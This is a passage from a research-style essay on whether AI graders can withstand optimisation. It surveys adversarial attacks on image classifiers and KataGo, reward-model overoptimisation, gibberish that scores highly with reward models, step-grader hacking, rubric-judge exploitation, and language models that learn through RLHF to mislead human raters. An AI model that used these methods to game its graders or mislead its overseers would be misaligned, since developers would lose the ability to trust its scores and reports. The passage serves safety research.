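This kind of checking has covered only part of a much larger release by OpenAI. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the results, which came from an unreleased model, on 6 October 2026. The model worked on roughly 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*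 (2026).

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the unverified manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A kernel rejects a proof that contains such an error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to correct claims or clarify hypotheses. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs that had not been checked in Lean.

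Formalising a proof need not take longer than finding it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The company said that its model spent 88 hours on the solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. So the unchecked share of such a release could shrink quickly.

People would still have a lot to judge even if every proof were formalised. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven of them relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one was formally verified. Lean could have verified all 30, and he would still have had to decide which ones mattered. Several mathematicians also told *Scientific American* that some of the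 questions were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine about this. If they are right, the prover chose what to prove. The kernel's guarantee would be the same, but a verified result might not answer a question that anybody had wanted answered.

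### How far this answers Turner

A proof checker is a serious counterexample to the claim that no robust grader exists, unlike the earlier trivial ones, such as the one about chewing gum. It accepts proofs that its designers could never have written, and it works even if whoever wrote them cannot be trusted.

Turner had already granted that crisp tests such as checkmate are safe, so this does not refute his argument about plans for the real world. It does count against one of his supporting claims, that judging loses its advantage over planning once the planner knows how the judge works. In an interactive proof, the verifier keeps its advantage even though the prover can be arbitrarily stronger and knows everything about the verifier except its future random numbers. An exact criterion protects the verifier, which does not have to be intelligent.

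To use such a verifier on plans, designers would have to turn "this plan is good" into an exact statement. This is hard even for diamonds, because a proof that a factory will produce a tonne of them must start from premises about the machines, the suppliers and the laws of physics. A kernel can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true. The actor can choose convenient premises if it supplies them, and if the designers do, it can look for plans about which the premises are wrong, which is the problem of planning with an imperfect world model. The statement may also leave out something the designers care about, such as whether the factory poisons a river.

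Formalising the question therefore moves the possible errors from the grader into the statement. This helps somewhat, because designers can study a few pages of definitions before any search begins and pay people to look for loopholes in them, whereas nobody can study 10⁵⁰ plans. Formalising may be enough for parts of a plan, since engineers can already state and prove that a program meets its specification. Some alignment proposals would demand a proof of safety for everything an AI does, but nobody has yet written the statement to be proved for an ambitious plan in the open world.

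Debate is an attempt to do without a separate criterion by using human judgement of small questions instead. Its theorems therefore hold only if people judge those questions correctly. A dishonest debater can influence which question the judge finally faces, and so can steer the debate towards the kind that people get wrong.

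## Experiments with image classifiers and Go programs

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel photographs by changing them too slightly for people to notice. Researchers have tried to prevent this ever since, so image classification has the longest experimental record on robustness. The record for Go programs is shorter, but attacking them is more like attacking a grader of plans, because the attacker can make any legal move and doesn't have to stay close to an ordinary input.

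### Training on attacks

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network while it is learning and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. For images x with labels y, a network f with parameters θ, and a measure of error L, the aim is to find

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here δ is the attacker's change to the image and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker searches for the most damaging change (the inner maximum), and the designers search for a network that does well on average against such changes (the outer minimum). On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, the attacker may usually change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%.

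Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if each can move up or down by eight brightness levels, one image has up to 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the shortcut that training uses instead. The procedure starts from a small random change to the image. In each round, it works out which way to move each pixel value to increase the error, moves every value by 2/255 in that direction, and pulls back any value that has gone more than 8/255 from the original. Ten rounds are common, and they make training take about nine times as much computation. The network learns to withstand the changes that this procedure finds, but the procedure may miss others that still cause errors.

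Tests of robustness have the same gap. The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four kinds of attack and counts an image as robustly classified only if they all fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that the score is an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed where these four failed.

### Defences that fell to attackers who knew about them

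Many defences looked strong until someone who knew how they worked attacked them. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research group FAR.AI wrote that it knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. It argued that the unbroken defences were the ones nobody had made a concerted effort to break.

One common reason a defence wrongly appears to work is that it disables the test without fixing the errors. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value before the network sees the image, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output. An attack that follows the slope of the error then finds no slope and stops, even though the adversarial inputs still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating how to change the image, then try the result on the defended network.

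For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. It also recommends scoring a defence by the best attack on each image. If two attacks each fool the classifier on 30% of the images, with no overlap, the classifier is 70% accurate against either attack alone but only 40% accurate against someone who tries both.

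Adaptive attacks can also be badly designed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence that its developers had tested mostly against attackers unaware of it. Their one adaptive attack did about as well as the others, which should have worried them, since knowing the defence ought to help an attacker a lot. This attack averaged several finished changes to an image, each produced by an attack that already worked poorly.

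*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper about attackers who hide instructions in material that a model reads, found that many academic evaluations of language-model defences still used attacks that do not adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks against published language-model defences and got past most of them.

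A fixed grader is in the same position as these defences, because the actor searches after the designers have finished. Given this record, it is unwise to trust a claim that a grader is robust in sense (c) if the claim rests on attacks designed before the grader. The record can't show that every defence will fail, and adversarial training has held up better than most.

### Certificates

Random smoothing avoids the problem of untried attacks by proving that no small change can alter the answer. The method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the image, and takes the most common label. Suppose a share p of the copies, more than half, come out as "dog". Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that the answer will still be "dog" after any change to the image shorter than

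σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the "dog" images from the rest and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. Moving it a distance d then lowers the share of copies classified as "dog" from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

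With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is about 1.16. On a photograph with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, that covers any change to a single value, but a change spread evenly over all the values must be less than one brightness level each. The certificate holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power, apart from a small chance that the sampled copies gave a misleading p. It guarantees only that the label stays the same within that distance, not that the label is correct.

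In 2022 a method called DensePure set the record for certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that it correctly classified and certified 77.8% of images against small changes, and 54.6% against changes three times as large, which people still could not see. Ten years earlier, AlexNet had correctly classified 62% of unaltered images.

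### How robust the best classifiers are

An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 labelled 94.78% of unaltered photographs correctly, but none of them robustly. Adversarial training has greatly improved robustness. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, a survey from July 2026, classifies 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.6% when they are unaltered, compared with 99.5% of unaltered images for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much, the 30 robust models average 46.69% under attack and 73.12% on unaltered images, where the best ordinary model reaches 91%. None of the survey's 98 CIFAR-10 models is newer than 2024, so these figures may understate what current methods could do.

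To find out how much further scale could take this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 data. With data as good as the real thing, the error followed

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but E remains. The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Their own best network reached 73.71%, and they estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

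The human level in this comparison comes from a small experiment in which three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which their best network failed under attack. They got about 64% right on average. Assuming people would get all the others right, their overall accuracy is 90.46%. But the attacks were built to fool the network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks built to fool them.

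Some of the network's failures also came from invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 altered images no longer matched their labels, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like something else. Without these images, the network's accuracy is 79.49% and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%. Counting them had made the network seem further from a perfect score than it was, but a large gap remains after removing them.

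All these figures are for small changes to real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues ran a search on 18 networks that is closer to what an actor could do if it may submit anything. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that the image showed, say, a cat. Nearly all the resulting images still looked like noise to people. This was true for most categories even with a network that was 71% accurate under attack. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about real photographs that they classify correctly. So if such a network were the grader, an actor trying for the highest "cat" score would do better to submit noise than a real photograph of a cat.

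Salvatore and colleagues also estimated the number of independent directions in which the images that pass for one category vary. The estimate was about 10 for real photographs, about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the ordinary network, and about 250 for the most robust networks. More robust networks had lower estimates, and their few recognisable images came from the categories with the lowest estimates. This correlation supports, but does not prove, the idea that classifiers are fragile because they accept far too many images. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as it passes 90%, which favours noisy results. This affects the measurements, but not the finding that these inputs exist and are easy to reach. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, reaches the conclusion in its title.

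### An attack on a superhuman Go program

Classifiers may be fragile only because they are not yet good enough at their task. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any person.

Go should favour the defender. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it has always trained against an opponent that was trying to beat it. The attacker can only place a stone or pass. KataGo also checks its neural network's suggested moves and estimated chance of winning with a tree search, which explores how the game might continue and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move, roughly the number of positions examined. The rules also determine the winner exactly, which is the kind of test Turner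 considers safe, but only once the game is over. Until then, KataGo has to rely on a learned grader of unfinished positions.

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It faced earlier, weaker versions first, then stronger ones with more search. The first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

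The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, and the opponent found a deeper flaw. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. With 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

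The opponent loses to amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo's grader badly misjudges these rings. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help.

These results show that very high average skill does not guarantee robustness in the worst case. They do not rule out robust systems in the future, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. People can easily learn to defend against the trick, so there is a sound way to judge these positions that KataGo's training had failed to find.

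### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on positions where the ring attack was under way, using them to start a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. Later versions defended well against the original opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further, and it won 47% of games against a patched version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Some researchers had suspected that convolutional networks could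 not properly follow a large ring. For each defence, Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents:

| Defence | What the new opponent does | Defender's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions | Captures a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captures a long ring, leaving many of its own stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
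| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captures a ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Captures a ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The first opponent exploits a new kind of mistake, in which KataGo gives away the two stones, a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing, and a group it had counted as dead survives. The other four opponents all capture rings of stones. These attacks look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to defend against, but training on one kind did not protect the programs against the next. The transformer failed too, so convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter a strategy that exploits its blind spot.

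They also found that any one fixed attack is easy to stop, so training on a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually leave no new ones to find. Nine rounds of training did not come close to that. This is what Arbital's warning about patches would look like in practice, with each new attack nearly identical to the one the designers had just blocked.

### What more computation does to the attacker's costs

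Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to 10 million, about 2,400 times as much, reduced the ring attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker needed more compute for each gain in win rate against versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. They think much more of this training plausibly could make KataGo require too much compute to exploit.

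Search and adversarial training worked better together. One opponent, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the nine-round program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, where further training had stopped helping. The original attack on the undefended KataGo, by contrast, had carried over quickly to higher visits. Another opponent won 42% of games against the nine-round program at 65,536 visits, but its training used 26% as much compute as the program's. The defence did little with less search. At 256 visits, an attacker learned to beat the nine-round program sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended one.

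During the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much compute to find attacks as to train the program to stop them. Designers who want to train against many attacks have to repeat that search many times, while an attacker needs only one attack that works on the finished program. Successful attacks in these experiments often took far less compute than the defender's training. An actor in an alignment scheme could easily have at least as much compute as its grader.

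## Experiments with reward models, language-model judges and human raters

Unlike the winner of a Go game, the quality of an essay or a plan can't be determined by rules. Developers who train language models on such tasks rely on people, on language models prompted to act as judges, or on reward models, which learn to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. To find out whether an actor is exploiting one of these graders, an experimenter needs a better estimate of the text's quality than the grader gives. Experiments differ mainly in where they get that estimate, and the source limits what they can show about plans too long for anyone to check.

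### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true value of an answer. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

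They used two methods to optimise answers against the small model's score. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far the answers had moved from the base distribution. Their measure, the KL divergence, takes each answer the optimised system gives, asks how many times likelier the optimisation has made it, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

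- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the grader and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how fast the grader's errors reduce that improvement.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and the gain is 1.25. Drawing 60,000 answers reduces the gain to 1.16, and by about 200 billion the formula puts it back at zero. With a better grader, for which β is 0.1, those 200 billion answers would bring the gain to its peak of 2.5. (Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and found that it predicted results up to 60,000. Nobody has tested it at 200 billion.)

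The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 and falls to zero at d = 12.2. In the experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n but moved much further from the base distribution to reach it, so the divergence is a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

Larger graders withstood more optimisation, because β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced the gap between the two models' scores.

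The size of the actor mattered less than Turner's argument suggests. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both peaked at almost the same distance, and the grader overrated both by almost the same amount. This is weak evidence that a more capable actor does not necessarily exploit a fixed grader more. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the grader deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

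Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the grader learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the grader's training data, it may keep rewarding extra length that no longer helps.

One question from the experiment shows both the effect and a weakness of the design. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The language model's first 10 answers included "A sponge", and the small reward model chose it. From 100 answers, the small reward model chose one about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower than the sponge. From 30,000, it chose a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct even when they are wrong, so it measures how far one grader departs from another and can't reveal a flaw that both share.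 This limitation matters for plans too long to check, because the worry there is that the best available grader is wrong.

The same curve appears in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results.

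### What more feedback buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a simple rule for the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained graders with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each grader, they searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n, the number of answers searched per prompt.

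The peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest grader, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for the square root. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. So the evidence that the peak grows very slowly with M is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

A simple model explains why. Suppose the true values of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. Aouad and colleagues prove that whatever grader the designers build from the comparisons, the average gain is at most

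σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the base distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model they give no information about any other answer. The actor can therefore do no better than to take the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the highest of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N). If half of all answers are relevant, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.7σ. Doubling that limit takes a trillion comparisons.

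The bound also implies that an actor that searches ten times as many answers needs a grader trained on about ten times as many comparisons to benefit fully, because K is about log n − 1 for best-of-n. If this held for plans, no feasible amount of feedback would be enough for a search through 10⁵⁰ of them. But the model leaves out generalisation, which is the reason for training a grader at all. A person who has compared a few hundred bridge designs can, to some extent, judge one they have never seen. The slow growth in the experiments suggests that generalisation did not overcome this limit for these reward models, though graders that understood more might do better.

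### Nonsense that outscores good answers

The answers in those experiments came from a language model trained to write sensibly. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find text that a reward model would score highly, whether or not the text meant anything. The training used only the reward model's scores, not its parameters.

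One target was the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The other came from the same developer but used a different base model. Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of the search and compared the results with answers by GPT-5 to the same 100 prompts:

| Text | Mean score, top-ranked model | Share beating GPT-5 | Mean score, second model | Share beating GPT-5 |
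|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random text | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Search, version A | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Search, version B | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The winning texts were strings of programming terms, punctuation and words from several languages. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one of these strings scored 43.75 on the top-ranked model, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

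The top-ranked model correctly gave random gibberish low scores, so a designer who tested it only on gibberish would have missed its errors. In version B, even the attacker's own outputs beat GPT-5 only about 1% of the time before training. The errors were rare, but the search still found them, as Turner predicts. Kwa and colleagues had searched a different reward model and found no enormous scores, but failing to find such errors is poor evidence that a grader has none.

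These reward models are clearly not robust in sense (b), or in sense (c) against this attacker, but it is less clear how much this matters in practice. Anyone who read the outputs would reject them. Developers also usually penalise a model for straying far from ordinary text, and Zhang and colleagues did not. An actor that has to write readable plans would need to find different errors in the reward models.

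### Graders of reasoning steps

A designer might hope to grade a long piece of work by grading its steps. Process reward models do this for mathematics by scoring each step of a solution. Exploitation of these models is easy to measure because the final answer is either right or wrong.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with a step grader's score as the only reward. With a grader from Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 out of 1, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With a grader from Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to reply to every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

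The Qwen grader looks for wrong steps, and the researchers scored each solution by its worst step, so a reply with no mathematics in it had no mistakes to lose marks for. The Skywork grader estimates the chance of eventual success, and the model trained against it learned to write elaborate but flawed arguments. When Tiwari and colleagues had these arguments reworded without changing the mathematics, the average score on new problems fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The average before training was 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

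They also tested the graders by searching for short strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. One such string raised the small Skywork grader's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on new problems. The search raised a larger Skywork grader's scores much less, and did not raise the Qwen grader's. The Qwen grader was robust in sense (c) against this search, so a designer who had run only this test would have chosen it, but it failed completely under reinforcement learning.

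The study used only eight problems in the search and eight more to check the results. The language model could also solve few AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning a high score honestly. A stronger model might have gained more from real solutions. But many actors will face tasks beyond their ability, and on those tasks an honest plan is unlikely to outscore one that exploits the grader's errors.

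### Judges selected for their mistakes

Researchers who test whether language models can be made to produce harmful text rely on other language models to judge the results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels on 6,642 responses, most of them produced by attempts to get around a model's safety training. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a harmful response above a harmless one, depending on the attack.

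The results don't show that optimisation defeated the judges, because some judges were also near chance on responses to plain requests that nobody had optimised, and accuracy showed no clear trend as an attack went on. The human labellers saw only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which lowered all the scores by removing the obvious refusals that any judge would have got right. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier.

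The human labels give better evidence about selection. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, so most of the flags were false alarms. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but after a correction for false alarms it was the least successful. This is an example of the optimiser's curse. Drawing thousands of responses and keeping the flagged ones was enough to collect the judge's errors, so the attack did not need to target them.

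### Judges with a checklist

Developers often give a judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria with weights, instead of asking how good an answer is overall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a judge's score as the sum of true quality, random noise and a bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Training exploits the judge when it increases the bias part of the score instead of the true quality.

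In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three much more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers. To measure reward hacking, the researchers regularly took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

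With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The weak judge's scores climbed steeply, while the panel's improved much less and levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained against the weak judge lost a quarter of its improvement in the second half of training, while the one trained against the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

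The panel is also fallible, although its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. A constant bias in the panel would not explain the result because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out about a similar comparison, a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down but cannot make two curves diverge during training.

These results give some support to Shah's reply to Turner, since the stronger judge was far larger than the model it graded, and exploitation persisted but did not grow. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only against the weak judge, so their results do not show how well the stronger judge would hold up against a model closer to it in size.

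A more accurate judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. When strong judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model to the one trained against the stronger judge. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, optimisation can sacrifice whatever the score leaves out, a kind of failure described by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

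### Grading research plans

The experiment in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to Turner's set-up, because its grader scores plans. Language models extracted research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten criteria that a good plan should meet. The researchers then trained a model to write plans of at most 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans against the criteria, while the model writing the plans saw only the goal.

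The training grader's scores rose throughout the run. Scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rose with them at first but began to diverge after about 120 steps. Later plans included more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling the training grader. On cost and effort, the training grader's scores rose while Claude Sonnet 4's fell.

The researchers stopped training at step 100 and asked 25 machine learning experts to compare the model's plans for 100 research goals from before and after training. Three experts judged each pair and had 45 minutes to do it. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the earlier plans. However, they usually found the trained model's plans less feasible, meaning they had more unnecessary steps and complexity.

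An imperfect grader produced better plans, at least in the opinion of experts, which is evidence that a grader can be useful without being robust. The result doesn't show that the grader would withstand an intensive search, because the experts never saw plans from later in training, when the two graders disagreed. The researchers also knew when to stop training only because they had a stronger grader for comparison. They point out that developers of the most capable models have no such grader and would have to ask human experts instead.

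The experts predicted that the trained model's plans would lead to better results 73% of the time, but nobody carried out any of the plans. If some plans contained a flaw that only the experiment itself would expose, both the experts and the graders would have missed it. A person can also study a 750-word plan closely in 45 minutes, but many of the plans described in alignment proposals would take longer.

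Chemists have made a similar comparison with designs for molecules. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, searched for molecules that a learned model predicted would be biologically active, then scored them with other models trained for the same purpose. The other models' scores lagged behind, even when the only difference was the random starting point of training, so part of the apparent improvement was specific to one grader. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, attributed the gap to the predictive models rather than the search, and found that it closed with more suitable models. A search therefore does not always exploit a learned grader's errors. But models trained on similar data can be wrong about the same molecule, so their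 agreement is not a substitute for a laboratory test.

### People as graders

Researchers have shown that optimising for human approval can make people worse at spotting errors, but no experiment has produced anything close to the plan Turner imagined, which impairs a whole panel of human graders.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a language model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems, with three to ten minutes for each. Training the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, without any instruction to mislead, made its answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

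This design comes closest to the problem of plans too long to check. The raters did not have time to work out the right answers. The researchers knew those answers, so they could count the raters' mistakes directly instead of relying on a stronger grader's opinion. The result depends on the time limit, and raters with a day for each answer would presumably have caught more errors. But a plan for a large project could take months to check, and its graders might be as short of time as these raters were.

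Image experiments have tested whether people share any weaknesses with neural networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to mislead several networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations influenced which category people chose. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave people unlimited time to compare two altered versions of a picture and say which looked more like, for example, a cat. Participants chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were very slight.

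These effects are far weaker than those on networks, but the researchers optimised the pictures against networks and then tried them on people. An attacker might do better if it could make thousands of attempts on a person directly and get a score for each. People have some protection because they are slow and expensive to query, although an attacker could practise on a model trained to predict their judgements.

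Text gives an actor more ways to influence a person than a slightly altered photograph does. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result measures influence rather than error, since giving to charity is not a mistake, but it still matters for a grader who reads the actor's own case for its plan. Showing the grader all the reasoning behind a plan, as Shah proposes, would expose more of the plan's flaws but would also give a persuasive actor more material for persuading the grader.

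## Experiments and bounds on hardening the grader or limiting the search

Most of the graders in those experiments had no special protection. Designers can train a grader to withstand attacks, or limit how hard the actor searches for high scores. Researchers have tested both approaches on reward models, and a few of the limits have mathematical guarantees.

### Training reward models on attacks

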